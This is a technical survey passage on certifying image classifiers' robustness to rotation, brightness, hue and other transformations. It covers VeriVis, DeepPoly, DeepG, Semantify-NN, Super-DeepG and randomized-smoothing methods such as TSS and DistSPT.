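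It is unclear how narrow failures usually are. Ruiz and colleagues expected them to form connected regions. To check, they started from a failing face, tested its neighbours on a grid, then tested the neighbours of each one that failed. With two parameters, they found such a region for one of four networks and no failures for the other three. Sampling finds wide regions easily. The scene that Inception-v3 got wrong in the braking study looked isolated, but Dreossi and colleagues sampled only 1,000 points in three dimensions, too few to measure the size of a failing region.

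### When a grid becomes a proof

A tester can close the gaps between tested angles by limiting how fast the network's answer can change. Let M(θ) be the score of the correct label minus the highest other score, so that the classifier is right whenever M is positive. Suppose M changes by at most L per degree, and the tester finds that it is at least m at every point of a grid with spacing s. Any angle between two grid points is at most s/2 from the nearer one, so

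M(θ) ≥ m − L × s/2.

This is positive if s < 2m/L, and the grid is then a proof for the whole range. With 1,000 points over 60 degrees, the spacing is about 0.06 degrees. With a smallest margin of 2, the proof works if L is below about 66 per degree.

L is hard to find. The steepest change among the tested angles isn't enough, because the score could change faster somewhere else. In their formalization of robustness, Dreossi and colleagues describe CLEVER, a method that estimates the rate from a sample of gradients. The estimate can be a useful guide, but a proof needs an upper bound on how fast M can change. One way to get that bound is to work out how much each layer of the network can amplify a change and multiply the results. The product is usually much larger than the true rate, so the grid has to be extremely fine. There may also be no finite L if the generator rounds pixel positions,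 because the image then jumps at certain angles and M can jump with it. Later proofs for rotation used linear bounds over short intervals of angles instead of one rate for the whole range.

The other difficulty is the number of evaluations. A grid with 1,000 points per parameter needs a thousand evaluations for one parameter and a billion for three. At six milliseconds per image, checking a single starting photograph would take six seconds with one parameter and almost ten weeks with three. The position and orientation of an object take six numbers, which would require 10¹⁸ evaluations. The spacing also has to shrink as parameters are added, because a point in the middle of a grid cell differs from the nearest grid point in every parameter at once. If each of three parameters can change M at the rate L, the spacing has to be below 2m/(3L). An exhaustive grid is therefore practical only for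 one or perhaps two parameters.

### VeriVis and the finite number of images

Pei, Cao and colleagues (2017) did not need L in *Towards Practical Verification of Machine Learning*. A digital image has a finite number of pixels and brightness levels, so many slightly different parameter values produce exactly the same image. Their program, VeriVis, calculates the parameter values at which the image changes and tests each distinct image once.

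VeriVis can easily list every distinct image that a brightness change produces, because only whole brightness levels count. A range from −100 to +100 gives about 200 images. Rotation is harder because each pixel moves along an arc, and the program rounds its position to the nearest place on the pixel grid. The image changes only when some pixel crosses the halfway line between two places. VeriVis calculates the angles of all these crossings, sorts them and tests one angle for each resulting image. Rotating a 224 by 224 pixel picture by up to two degrees either way produces at most 95,496 images, and a 299 by 299 pixel picture produces at most 225,552.

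Passing on every image gives the network a deterministic certificate for that photograph, and any failure is a counterexample. VeriVis runs the network without analysing its layers, so it works on large networks and even on commercial services whose internals are secret. Running the network also avoids most rounding problems, provided that the deployed network uses the same hardware and software as in the test.

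Pei and colleagues used VeriVis to test ten networks and five commercial image-recognition services on up to 12 transformations, and found failures in every system. Checking the VGG-19 classifier on one photograph took five seconds on a laptop for brightness and 12 minutes for rotation. For brightness, VeriVis found up to 64.8 times as many failures as a gradient attack did. This ratio slightly overstates its advantage, because an attacker needs only one failure and VeriVis counts them all.

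They also report that VeriVis verified 31.7% of images on average. This figure matches the average for one network, MobileNet, over four simple image transformations: reflection and three filters that smooth the picture or spread its dark or light areas. Each transformation had only three or four variants, few enough to check without a special method. An image counted as verified if MobileNet kept its original label on every variant, even if that label was wrong. MobileNet was 70.7% accurate on the unaltered images, but a handful of variants was enough to make its answers inconsistent on most photographs. The result gives little indication of how often VeriVis can certify harder transformations, such as rotation.

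The two-degree limit on rotation is also very narrow. Covering 30 degrees either way, as Engstrom's grid attack did, would take about 15 times as many images, or roughly three hours per photograph. Combining transformations multiplies the counts, so two degrees of rotation with the brightness range would give up to 19 million images. On a commercial service that charges a tenth of a cent and takes about 0.9 seconds per query, checking one photograph over the two-degree range would cost about $95 and take a full day. Pei and colleagues left rotation out of their tests of commercial services.

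A more basic problem is that VeriVis doesn't blend neighbouring pixels, though image software often does. With blending, pixel values change gradually as the picture turns, which produces far more distinct images. A certificate for the rounded version doesn't cover the blended one. For a lamp moving through a 3D scene, there is usually no simple formula for the positions at which the image changes, so the method can't begin.

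### Operating conditions as parameter ranges

Proofs over parameters involve fewer dimensions and have another practical advantage, because engineers already describe operating conditions in physical terms. A driving system's operational design domain is the set of conditions it should be able to handle, such as road type, weather and time of day. Many of these translate directly into parameter ranges.

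Boeing's requirement for TaxiNet was in metres from the centreline, and Fremont and colleagues set the conditions as ranges: between 6 a.m. and 6 p.m., six types of cloud, with or without rain, and a starting position up to 8 metres from the centreline and up to 30 degrees off course. Someone who runs an airport can judge whether those ranges are wide enough, but not whether a network should tolerate a change of one brightness level per pixel. A certificate for that pixel change around a picture taken at noon also wouldn't cover the shadow that confused TaxiNet at 2 p.m.

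The ranges cover only the variations that someone chose to include. Fremont and colleagues at first varied the position and appearance of a tyre mark on the runway, then removed it because it had almost no effect on TaxiNet. That was reasonable for testing, but a certificate over the remaining six parameters would not cover tyre marks, which might affect a retrained network differently.

Nobody could have produced such a certificate in 2019. VerifAI treats the simulator as a black box, which lets it work with many industrial programs but gives a verifier no formula to analyse. Dreossi, Donzé and Seshia had written in 2017 that one could not expect to prove systems of this kind correct. Even for falsification, *Finding Safety Violations of AI-Enabled Control Systems* (2024) counted only a few early attempts on control systems that use AI. The researchers who wanted proofs began with changes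 they could write as short formulas, such as brightness and rotation.

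## 2017 to 2026: proofs over rotation, translation and colour changes

VeriVis avoided blending, so it could test every rotated image. With blending, rotating a photograph by even one degree produces infinitely many images, so a verifier has to cover the whole range of angles at once. Early methods handled rotation badly, mainly because they let each pixel vary separately, although a single angle determines every pixel's value.

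### Brightness and contrast as an extra layer

Kouvaros and Lomuscio (2018), in *Formal Verification of CNN-based Perception Systems*, placed the transformation in front of the network as an extra layer. For brightness and contrast, this layer computes

x′ = μx + ν

for every pixel, where μ sets the contrast and ν the brightness. The original value x is known, so x′ is linear in the two numbers that the attacker chooses, and both can vary continuously.

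Their tool, Venus, writes the network as a list of linear inequalities, some of which contain switches that must be 0 or 1. Take a unit that receives z and outputs y, which equals z if z is positive and zero otherwise. Four inequalities describe it exactly:

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ z + Mδ, y ≤ M(1 − δ).

Here M is a very large number and δ is the switch. Setting δ to 0 forces y = z, and setting it to 1 forces y = 0. A commercial solver then searches for a contrast, a brightness and a set of switches at which a wrong label scores at least as high as the correct one. Any such combination is a counterexample, and if none exists, the network is robust for that image. The method is complete because the encoding is exact.

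Shifts and changes of size were harder. Venus allowed only shifts by whole pixels and scaling by whole factors, with one switch for each. Kouvaros and Lomuscio tried to encode blending, but it needed so many switches that the solver became too slow. Instead, they let every pixel vary by up to a further ρ, which is a pixel norm-ball. A large enough ball contains all the blended images, but a counterexample may be a noisy image that no shift could produce.

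They tested a network with 1,481 units and 93% accuracy on MNIST, using 100 images that it classified correctly and a limit of 200 seconds per image. For the narrowest range of brightness and contrast, in which contrast changed by at most 1%, Venus finished all 100 images in about a second each and found two of them robust. For shifts of up to one pixel, it finished only five images and found none robust. These rates are surprisingly low for such small changes, and the added noise may partly explain them.

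Some of the numbers also conflict. The solver found seven images robust to shrinking by any factor from 2 to 9, but none robust to shrinking by factors 2 and 3 alone, where it left only three images undecided. An image robust over the wider range must also be robust over the narrower one, so the results can't both be right unless the tests used different images or different amounts of noise.

### Sliding a white pixel to the left

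A row of three pixels is enough to show why blending causes trouble. Let their values be 0, 1, 0, so that a white pixel sits between two black ones, and shift the row left by a distance t between 0 and 1. With linear interpolation, each new pixel is a mixture of the old pixel in its place, with weight 1 − t, and that pixel's right-hand neighbour, with weight t:

first pixel = (1 − t) × 0 + t × 1 = t,

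second pixel = (1 − t) × 1 + t × 0 = 1 − t.

The white pixel fades out in one place as it appears in the next, and the two values always add up to 1. Suppose the network adds these values, subtracts 0.5, and gives the right answer whenever the result is positive. The result is always 0.5, so the network is robust to this change.

Separate limits on each pixel lose this relation, as in the brightening example. An interval verifier tracks only that each pixel lies between 0 and 1, so it must allow any sum from 0 to 2, and the proof fails.

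Splitting the range of t into k equal pieces and verifying each separately helps, because the sum in each piece then lies between 1 − 1/k and 1 + 1/k. Three pieces are enough for a proof here. But each piece needs its own run of the verifier, and a real network with thousands of input pixels may need a great many pieces.

Bounds that are linear in t need no splitting here, because t + (1 − t) is exactly 1.

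Linear bounds can also be loose. If the row shifts by up to two pixels, the first pixel rises from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0. A straight line below this graph can be no higher than 0 at either end, and a line above it must reach at least 1 in the middle, so the best pair of lines is no tighter than the interval from 0 to 1. Cutting the range at t = 1 makes the lines exact again, so methods with linear bounds also split the range, but into fewer pieces.

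### DeepPoly and the first rotation proofs

DeepPoly is a verifier that Singh, Gehr and colleagues (2019), in *An Abstract Domain for Certifying Neural Networks*, built around linear bounds inside the network. It gives each unit one linear lower bound and one linear upper bound in terms of earlier units, along with an ordinary interval. The difficult case is a unit that replaces negative values by zero and whose input z may have either sign, with limits l < 0 < u. DeepPoly bounds the output y from above by the line

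y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l),

and from below by either y ≥ 0 or y ≥ z, whichever leaves less room between the lines.

One example in the DeepPoly paper has two inputs, a and b, each between −1 and 1. One unit computes a + b and another a − b, both replace negative results with zero, and the next layer adds the two outputs. Interval arithmetic bounds each output between 0 and 2, so its upper bound on the sum is 4. DeepPoly bounds the outputs from above by 0.5(a + b) + 1 and 0.5(a − b) + 1. When these are added, b cancels and leaves a + 2, which gives an upper bound of 3, closer to the true maximum of 2.

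Singh and colleagues also used DeepPoly to prove robustness to rotation with interpolation, and believed they were the first to do so. In their example, the attacker could add a little noise to every pixel and then rotate the image. Slides from a talk by Singh mention angles from −45 to 65 degrees and noise of 0.001. A single description of all the rotated images was too imprecise, so they divided the angles into small ranges and proved robustness for each range separately.

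Within each range, however, they described the rotated images with a separate interval for each pixel. DeepPoly could track relations between units inside the network, but the relation between the pixels and the angle had been lost before the image reached the first layer, as in the row of three pixels.

### DeepG fits a pair of lines to every pixel

Later in 2019, the same group at ETH Zurich published a remedy in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks* (Balunović, Baader and colleagues). The paper described DeepG, a program that computes bounds for each pixel that are linear in the parameters. Computing a pixel's value in a rotated image involves turning its position back by the angle, finding the four old pixels around that point, blending them, and adjusting contrast and brightness. DeepG treats these steps as one function p(θ) and puts a straight line below it and another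 above it.

For the lower line, it works as follows:

1. Pick values of θ at random from the range and compute p(θ) at each. Find the line b + wθ that is as close as possible to these values on average without rising above any of them. This is a linear program, which a standard solver can solve exactly.
2. Find out how far the line could rise above p(θ) between the sampled values. Let f(θ) = b + wθ − p(θ) be this violation. As in the proof from a grid of tests, a limit L on how fast f can change means that f is at most f(midpoint) + L × h/2 on an interval of width h. DeepG keeps splitting the interval with the highest limit until the limit is within a small tolerance of the largest violation it has found.
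3. Lower the line by the largest possible violation, so that it lies below p(θ) everywhere.

Step 2 works much better for a single pixel than for a whole network, because the pixel's formula p(θ) is short and its steepest slope is easy to bound.

Balunović and colleagues follow one pixel of an MNIST digit through these steps as the image turns by up to 45 degrees (0.785 radians). They sample the angles 0.1, 0.2, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.7, where the pixel's value is 0.98, 0.97, 0.92, 0.79 and 0.44. The fitted line, 1.07 − 0.9θ, can't be a valid lower bound because at θ = 0 it exceeds 1, the brightest possible value. Step 2 gives a violation of 0.08 with a tolerance of 0.02, and subtracting both from the fitted line gives the corrected line, 0.97 − 0.9θ.

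DeepG does this for every pixel, passes the lines to DeepPoly, and repeats the process for each piece of the parameter range. If DeepPoly proves the network robust on every piece, the network is robust over the whole range. With more than one parameter, the lines become planes, but the steps are the same. The random sampling in step 1 doesn't make the certificate probabilistic, because an unlucky sample only produces a worse line, which step 3 has to move further.

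### How much the lines helped

Balunović and colleagues compared DeepG with the interval method, which they extended to other transformations. They gave both methods about the same running time. They used networks with 9,618 units for MNIST and Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothes) and 45,216 units for CIFAR-10. They tried 100 random transformations of each image as an attack. The rates are shares of the images that the network classified correctly before any change.

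| Images | Transformation | Attack succeeded | Certified with intervals | Certified with DeepG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation ±30° | 0% | 7.1% | 87.8% |
| MNIST | Shift ±2 pixels in both directions | 1.0% | 0% | 77.0% |
| MNIST | Scaling ±5%, rotation ±5°, contrast ±5%, brightness ±0.01 | 0% | 0% | 34.0% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Scaling ±20% | 11.2% | 19.1% | 70.8% |
| Fashion-MNIST | Rotation ±10°, contrast ±2%, brightness ±0.01 | 3.6% | 0% | 71.4% |
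| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±10° | 10.8% | 28.4% | 87.8% |
| CIFAR-10 | Rotation ±2°, shearing ±2% | 5.6% | 0% | 54.2% |

Shearing slants an image, like italic type. For rotation of CIFAR-10 images, almost every image was either successfully attacked or certified by DeepG. For the combination of four changes to MNIST digits, the attack never succeeded, but DeepG certified only about a third of the images. The rest may be robust, or they may have failures that the attack's 100 random tries missed.

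DeepG also benefited from fitting its linear bounds to the whole chain of operations at once. Balunović and colleagues built an alternative that derived linear bounds for each addition and multiplication in turn and combined them. Each operation adds some slack, so the final bounds are loose. For shifts of up to a quarter of a pixel, the alternative certified 14% of images, compared with 90% for DeepG and none for intervals.

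DeepG needed surprisingly few samples. For rotation by up to 2 degrees combined with scaling by up to 5%, it certified 96.5% of images using 100 samples per pixel and a tolerance of 0.01, and computed the bounds in 1.2 seconds. With 10,000 samples and a far smaller tolerance, it certified 98.2% but took 46 seconds.

Training made at least as much difference as the verifier did. An MNIST network with ordinary training was 98.7% accurate, but DeepG certified only 12% of its images for shifts of up to two pixels, and the random attack succeeded on 52%. Training on randomly shifted images raised the certified share to 46.5%, and adding pixel noise as well raised it to 77%, probably because the slack between the lines acts like noise on the pixels. So a low certified rate may be due more to the network being hard to analyse than to its being easy to attack.

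Verification took much longer on larger networks. Balunović and colleagues certified 91.1% of images for a CIFAR-10 network with 312,000 units and 83.8% accuracy, but only for rotation by up to 2 degrees, and the verifier took almost nine minutes per image. Using intervals instead certified 1.3%. A network with 558,000 units took 27 minutes per image. Computing the lines took 25 seconds of that, so most of the time went into analysing the network.

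The reviewers at NeurIPS (2019), the conference that accepted the paper, called it apparently the first that could verify non-trivial combinations of such transformations.

### Semantify-NN and changes of colour

DeepG covered brightness and contrast but not hue, the position of a colour on the colour wheel. *Towards Verifying Robustness of Neural Networks Against A Family of Semantic Perturbations* (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2019) handled hue by returning to the idea of extra layers. Its framework, Semantify-NN, rewrites the transformation as a small neural network g and places it before the classifier F. The verifier then analyses F(g(θ)), whose only input is the parameter θ. A verifier designed for pixel norm-balls needs little modification to do this, because a range such as −0.5 to 0.5 is a norm-ball in one dimension.

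Hue converts neatly into layers. Put the colour wheel on a scale from 0 to 6, so that one unit is 60 degrees. As the hue h moves round the wheel, the red component of a fully saturated colour stays at 1 until h = 1, falls to 0 at h = 2, stays there until h = 4, and climbs back to 1 at h = 5. Writing (z)⁺ for z with negative values replaced by zero, this is

red(h) = 1 − (h − 1)⁺ + (h − 2)⁺ + (h − 4)⁺ − (h − 5)⁺.

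At h = 3, for example, the formula gives 1 − 2 + 1 = 0. It is exact and uses only the operations of an ordinary network layer. Green, blue, saturation (how vivid a colour is) and lightness have similar formulas.

The alternative is to calculate how much each pixel's value can change as the hue changes, and then certify a pixel norm-ball that contains all these changes. Mohapatra and colleagues did this in two ways, with the same allowance for every pixel and with a separate allowance for each. The table compares the second, which did better, with Semantify-NN on a six-layer CIFAR-10 network with 2,048 units per layer. It gives the average size of the change that each method could certify, and the average size at which a grid search found a failure. Saturation and lightness run from 0 to 1.

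| Change | Pixel norm-ball | Extra layers | Extra layers and splitting | Failure found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue | 0.028 | 0.347 | 0.974 | 1.456 |
| Saturation | 0.004 | 0.101 | 0.314 | 0.342 |
| Lightness | 0.001 | 0.047 | 0.244 | 0.263 |

For hue, Semantify-NN certified a range of 58 degrees on the colour wheel, about 35 times as wide as the range of less than two degrees certified using a norm ball. (The paper reports a 51-fold improvement, which doesn't match its own bounds.) The extra layers alone account for a factor of 12, and splitting the range accounts for the rest. For saturation and lightness, the largest certified changes are close to those at which the network fails, so a better verifier could add little.

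These averages come from 200 images and what Mohapatra and colleagues call random targeted attacks. Each certificate therefore probably rules out only one randomly chosen wrong label, which would make the bounds larger than if it had to rule out all of them.

### Why rotation needs so many pieces

Rotation is harder to handle this way. Each old pixel affects a given new pixel only over a very small range of angles, and its influence rises and falls so sharply within that range that straight lines fit it badly. With the extra layers alone, Semantify-NN certified rotations of up to 0.6 degrees on average for an MNIST network and 0.006 degrees for a CIFAR-10 network.

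Mohapatra and colleagues proved that choosing better lines can't remove all of this difficulty. A single run of this type of verifier ends with a linear function of the pixels that is positive for every image in the set, which proves that the classifier gives each one the correct label. A linear function that is positive for two images is also positive for their average, so a run that certifies a set of rotated images also certifies every mixture of them. The average of two rotated 3s can look like an 8, which a good classifier should label "8". If it does, no single run can certify a range that contains both rotations, and the verifier has to split the range.

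Ordinary splitting would have taken about 40,000 pieces, too many to run. Mohapatra and colleagues reduced the computation with a method they call implicit splitting. The verifier computes limits for each small piece, merges them at every layer into one interval per unit, and uses the merged limits to draw a single set of lines for all the pieces, so it needs only one full run. In a test on ten MNIST images, with each run covering half a degree, the average certified rotation was zero without implicit splitting, 40 degrees with five implicit pieces and 50 degrees with eight.

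The main tests divided the rotation range into half-degree intervals, each with 100 implicit pieces. The average certified rotation was 46.2 degrees for the MNIST network, while a grid search found failures at 51.4 degrees on average. For a German traffic-sign classifier, the averages were 31.5 and 33.4 degrees. The gap was much larger for the CIFAR-10 networks. For one of them, the averages were 14.8 and 37.5 degrees.

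These numbers can't be converted directly into DeepG's, which are shares of images certified over a fixed range. DeepG also blends pixels with the standard bilinear formula, while Semantify-NN weights each old pixel by its distance. A certificate from one therefore doesn't cover the images the other produces, although both papers call the transformation rotation.

For shifts and for square patches that hide part of the image, Mohapatra and colleagues listed the possibilities, as VeriVis had done, and considered only whole pixels. This took 0.1 to 1.4 seconds per network on average. They reported no running times for hue or rotation, so their claim that Semantify-NN is more efficient than DeepG is hard to check.

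### Super-DeepG and TinyImageNet

*Verification of Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks via Piecewise Linear Approximation* (Batten, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tightened DeepG's bounds by using several connected lines instead of one. In the three-pixel example, two lines are enough to follow the top of the tent exactly. FGV, a verifier from 2022, uses intervals again and compensates for their looseness by processing enormous numbers of tiny pieces quickly on a graphics processor (GPU).

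Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2026), at Airbus and the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, want to verify networks that detect runways during landing. Their method, Super-DeepG, was released in April 2026 and is described in *Certified geometric robustness*. It is designed to combine DeepG's linear bounds with FGV's speed. DeepG was slow partly because it called a solver for every pixel and then split intervals one after another, which a GPU does poorly. Super-DeepG replaces both steps with formulas that can process all pixels at once.

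For the fitting step, they proved that the best lower line touches at least one of the sampled points, because a line that touched none could be raised slightly to improve the fit. The program can take each sample in turn as the touching point, compute the best slope through it directly, and keep the best of these lines. For the correction step, the program cuts the range into N equal parts, measures the gap at each midpoint, and subtracts L × width/(2N) from the smallest gap, where L limits how fast the gap can change. This may use more midpoints than DeepG's selective splitting, but a GPU can handle them together.

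On the same networks and ranges as DeepG, Super-DeepG certified as many images or slightly more. For MNIST and rotation by up to 30 degrees, both certified 98 of 100 images, which were all the images the network classified correctly. DeepG took 211 seconds per image and Super-DeepG took 0.4. For CIFAR-10 and 10 degrees, both certified 65 of 100, and the time fell from about 40 minutes to less than eight seconds. Super-DeepG ran on a GPU and DeepG on a CPU, so these speed-ups of 526 and 315 times don't measure the effect of the new formulas alone. DeepG can't use a GPU, so users would still see a difference of this kind.

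Super-DeepG's speed also improves its certificates, because it can split the range of rotations into more pieces. With pieces of 6 degrees, it certified 86 of the MNIST images, while Batten and colleagues' tighter bounds certified 91. With pieces of one degree, it certified all 98 and was still about 70 times faster. Ten samples per pixel worked as well as a thousand. Using narrower pieces thus seems to help more than tightening the bounds on wide ones.

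Splitting doesn't make every method effective, however. On the CIFAR-10 network, FGV's certified share stopped rising at 23%, even when it split the 20-degree range into about ten million pieces and ran for more than seven minutes per image. FGV does much better on networks trained for interval bounds. On one such MNIST network, it certified 94.2% of images in 0.002 seconds each, while Super-DeepG took 0.17 seconds each to certify 94.3%.

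The hardest test was TinyImageNet, a collection of small photographs in 200 categories. Cohen and colleagues say that neither DeepG nor Batten and colleagues' method scales to networks for this dataset. They used a seven-layer network from the 2024 verification competition. The network had no special training for rotation and classified 59 of the 100 test images correctly.

| Change | Certified by FGV | Time per image | Certified by Super-DeepG | Time per image |
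|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotation ±5° | 10% | 10–11 s | 18% | 3.7 s |
| Scaling ±2% | 35% | 13 s | 36% | 4.3 s |
| Shearing ±2% | 47% | 9 s | 48% | 3.2 s |

FGV ran out of memory on rotation with smaller pieces. For scaling and shearing, the two programs certified nearly the same share of images, so Super-DeepG's main advantage there is speed. For rotation, Super-DeepG certified 18%, less than a third of the images that the network classifies correctly, over a range of angles that a slightly tilted camera would cover. The other 41 correctly classified images may still be robust.

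Training networks for interval bounds doesn't solve this problem. On TinyImageNet, networks trained this way classified only 26% to 27% of unaltered images correctly, and Super-DeepG certified 13% for rotation by up to 5 degrees. The ordinary network did better on both measures, although its results come from 100 images and the others from 10,000.

### From short formulas to other generators

Super-DeepG packages its bounds as a special first layer that the user adds to the network. As in Semantify-NN, the verifier therefore takes the parameter as its input and analyses the generator and the network as one function. Later work on learned generators and renderers adopted this arrangement. A learned generator is already a network, so a verifier can analyse it together with the classifier without anyone rewriting a formula as layers.

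Renderers are more difficult because a pixel's value depends on which object is in front, and a proof requires working out how fast that value can change as the camera moves. For a flat surface, such as a sign or a runway, a short formula called a homography still describes the change of viewpoint, and *Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (2026) applies a Lipschitz argument to it.

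Like an exhaustive grid, splitting also becomes impractical with many parameters. Super-DeepG took less than a hundredth of a second for each of its 60 pieces on MNIST. At that speed, splitting each of a camera's six parameters into 60 pieces would take about ten years per image.

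## 2020 to 2022: guarantees from randomly sampled transformations

In 2019, the verifiers that could handle blended rotations worked only on small images and on networks with at most a few hundred thousand units. ResNet-50, a standard ImageNet classifier, has millions of units and takes colour images of 224 by 224 pixels. *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* (Fischer, Baader and Vechev, 2020) explains that complete verifiers take too long on a network of this size, while incomplete ones lose too much precision because each layer adds slack to the bounds.

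Randomized smoothing takes a majority vote over the network's predictions, so it doesn't need to analyze the layers. In 2019, Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter used it to certify ImageNet classifiers against pixel noise of limited Euclidean size. A year later, Fischer's group and the TSS team adapted it to an attacker who chooses a parameter.

### The radius for a brightness shift

Suppose the attacker adds an amount b to every pixel. The defender draws a random number ε from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, adds it to every pixel of the image that arrives, runs the network F, and repeats this many times. The smoothed classifier's answer is the label that F gives most often. On the original image, F gives the correct label y with probability at least p, and p is above one half. The largest safe b follows in four steps:

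1. Brightness shifts add up. Brightening by b and then by ε is the same as brightening once by b + ε, so the attack only moves the centre of the noise from 0 to b.
2. Let A be the set of total shifts at which F answers y. The defender knows that noise centred on 0 lands in A with probability at least p, and nothing else about A.
3. For a positive b, the worst possible A contains every shift below some cut-off c and none above it. A result from statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, shows that no other set of the same probability loses more when the centre moves to b. The cut-off is c = σΦ⁻¹(p), where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of that function.
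4. After the attack, the probability of A is still at least Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − b/σ). This is above one half as long as b < σΦ⁻¹(p).

The same argument works for darkening, so the certified radius is

|b| < σΦ⁻¹(p).

With σ = 0.2 and p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is about 2.33 and the radius is about 0.47, almost half the distance from black to white. If the defender also has an upper bound q on the runner-up label's probability, the radius becomes (σ/2)(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)), which can be larger.

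The calculation lets pixel values go below 0 and above 1, which ordinary image files do not allow. With clipping, a pixel at 0.8 that rises by 0.4 stops at 1, and lowering it by 0.4 then gives 0.6 instead of 0.8. Two successive shifts are therefore no longer always equivalent to a single shift by their sum, so step 1 fails. Li and colleagues also leave out clipping in TSS, so their brightness certificates have the same limitation.

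Smoothing with separate noise on every pixel gives the same formula, but the radius is then a Euclidean distance. For an ImageNet photograph, a brightness shift of b has a Euclidean length of about 388b. A radius of 0.47 would therefore cover shifts of only about 0.0012, less than a third of one grey level. (The comparison assumes the same p for both kinds of noise, which a real network would not give exactly.)

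### The chance of error

For brightness, Li and colleagues estimated p from 100,000 samples per image and calculated a lower limit that has at most a 0.1% chance of being too high. If about 99.1% of the samples get the correct label, that limit is about 0.99. The sample size caps the radius at about 3.8σ, because the lower limit is only 0.99993 even if all 100,000 samples agree.

The certificate applies to the vote, not to F alone, a distinction that *Position* (2025) also makes in its critique of what certificates contribute to security. An engineer who certifies the vote but deploys F alone to save time has no guarantee. Engineers may be tempted to do this because certification takes thousands to tens of thousands of runs per image, according to *LipNeXt* (2026), which develops a deterministic alternative for pixel noise.

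*LipNeXt* also argues that even a 0.1% rate of false certificates is too high for security-critical uses. This objection seems weaker than the one about computation, because when all samples agree, reducing the chance of error from one in a thousand to one in a million only doubles the number of samples needed for the same limit on p.

### Blur, contrast and whole-pixel shifts

Li and colleagues call a transformation resolvable if applying it twice always has the same effect as applying it once with some other parameter. Gaussian blur is resolvable because the squared widths of two blurs add up. Shifts by whole pixels also add up if the program fills the empty edge with a mirror image of the picture, but not if it fills the edge with black, because pixels that leave the frame are then lost.

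Contrast and brightness together are resolvable but not additive. If the generator computes eᵏ(x + b), applying it with k and b and then with k′ and b′ gives

eᵏ⁺ᵏ′(x + b + e⁻ᵏb′).

The attacker's contrast change k rescales the defender's random brightness shift b′, so the spread of the noise changes as well as its centre. Li and colleagues derived an additional bound on how much this can lower p.

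The best noise also depends on the transformation. A blur can't have a negative width, so the defender can draw the width from a distribution with only positive values. In tests, exponential noise gave a larger average certified radius for blur than uniform noise or the positive half of a normal distribution.

### Two half-pixel shifts

Rotation breaks step 1 of the derivation because turning a photograph by 15 degrees twice does not give quite the same picture as turning it by 30 degrees once. Each turn blends neighboring pixels, and the row of three pixels with values 0, 1, 0 shows the effect. Shifting it left by half a pixel, with blending, gives 0.5, 0.5, 0, and another half-pixel shift gives 0.5, 0.25, 0. A single whole-pixel shift gives 1, 0, 0, which is much sharper.

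The defender's random rotation therefore blends the attacker's image for the second time but the original for the first. The two votes are taken over different collections of images, so the certificate for one no longer carries over to the other.

Fischer and colleagues solved this by nesting one vote inside another. The inner vote uses pixel noise, and its answer cannot change if the image changes by less than E in Euclidean distance. The outer vote uses rotations by random angles. If the difference between rotating twice and rotating once by the total angle is always smaller than E, the inner vote gives both images the same label. Rotations then add up for the outer vote as brightness shifts do, and the same formula gives a radius in degrees.

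The paper offers three methods for finding E, which is the difficult step. BaseSPT ignores the blending error, so it gives no certificate, but it is a useful defence. When an attack picked the worst of 100 random angles within 30 degrees, an ordinary ImageNet network was 56% accurate on the resulting images. Taking a vote of the same network's predictions over 1,000 random rotations of each of these images raised accuracy to 76% without retraining.

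DistSPT measures the blending error on training images and sets E to about 1.5 times the largest error found. This gives a distributional guarantee, which applies to images drawn at random from the same source. Fischer and colleagues checked that E is large enough for at least 99% of such images. They accepted a 1% chance of error in the outer vote and subtracted the remaining chances of failure from p before computing the radius.

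IndivSPT gives a guarantee for the particular image that arrives, which the attacker may already have rotated. The defender doesn't have the original, so the program works backwards to compute an interval for each pixel, such that the intervals together contain every original that could have produced this image. It then bounds the blending error over all these possible originals. For MNIST digits rotated by up to 10 degrees, the vote was correct on 98% of attacked images, and IndivSPT certified 76% of these, taking about 46 seconds for each. The paper's main text has results only for MNIST, and according to the paper, the backward step can lose a lot of precision.

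### The 73% on Restricted ImageNet

Fischer and colleagues' headline result is a distributional accuracy of 73% for rotations of up to 30 degrees on Restricted ImageNet, a ten-category version of ImageNet. The certified radius varied from image to image. At least half of the certified images reached the full 30 degrees, but a quarter had a radius of 12.15 degrees or less. So only about 37% to 55% of the test images had a certificate for the whole range.

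A more serious limitation, which Fischer and colleagues acknowledge, is that the certificate for large images formally covers only random attacks. Finding the largest blending error over all the attacker's angles took too long, so the program used the largest over ten random angles. The full calculation gave similar values where they could run it, so the sampled maximum may be close to the true one, but it is not a proof against an attacker who chooses the angle. With the same restriction, DistSPT certified 23% of images on the full ImageNet, with a median radius of about 16 degrees.

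The implementations also had bugs. Another version of *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing* thanks two members of the TSS team for pointing one out, and the TSS paper thanks Adel Bibi, a co-author of the later DeformRS, for finding one in the TSS code. Such bugs can invalidate the certificates a program computes, and few people had independently read the code.

### TSS puts a grid over the angles

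Li and colleagues' method for rotation does not use random rotations at all. It is a version of the proof from a grid of tests:

1. Choose N evenly spaced angles and rotate the photograph to each of them.
2. At each angle, take a vote under pixel noise and compute its certified Euclidean radius. Let R be the smallest of these radii.
3. Find an upper bound M on the Euclidean distance from any rotated image in the range to the nearest one on the grid.
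4. If M < R, every rotated image lies inside a certified ball, so the vote is correct over the whole range.

A grid over the network's score had been impractical because nobody could find a useful limit on how fast the score changes. In TSS, the vote keeps the prediction stable under small changes to the image, so step 3 only needs a limit on how fast the image changes. That limit is easy to compute from how far each pixel is from the centre, since outer pixels move faster, and how bright the pixels along its path are. Pixels near the corners would enter and leave the frame abruptly, so TSS blacks out everything outside a central circle.

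To tighten M, the program places a second, finer grid between the N angles. It computes the rotated images there but doesn't run the network on them. For CIFAR-10, it used 556 angles with 200 finer points per interval, and bounding the distance took less than two seconds per image. The votes take much more computation, with up to 10,000 samples per angle. To reduce this, the program moves on to the next angle as soon as R is clearly large enough and stops at the first angle that fails.

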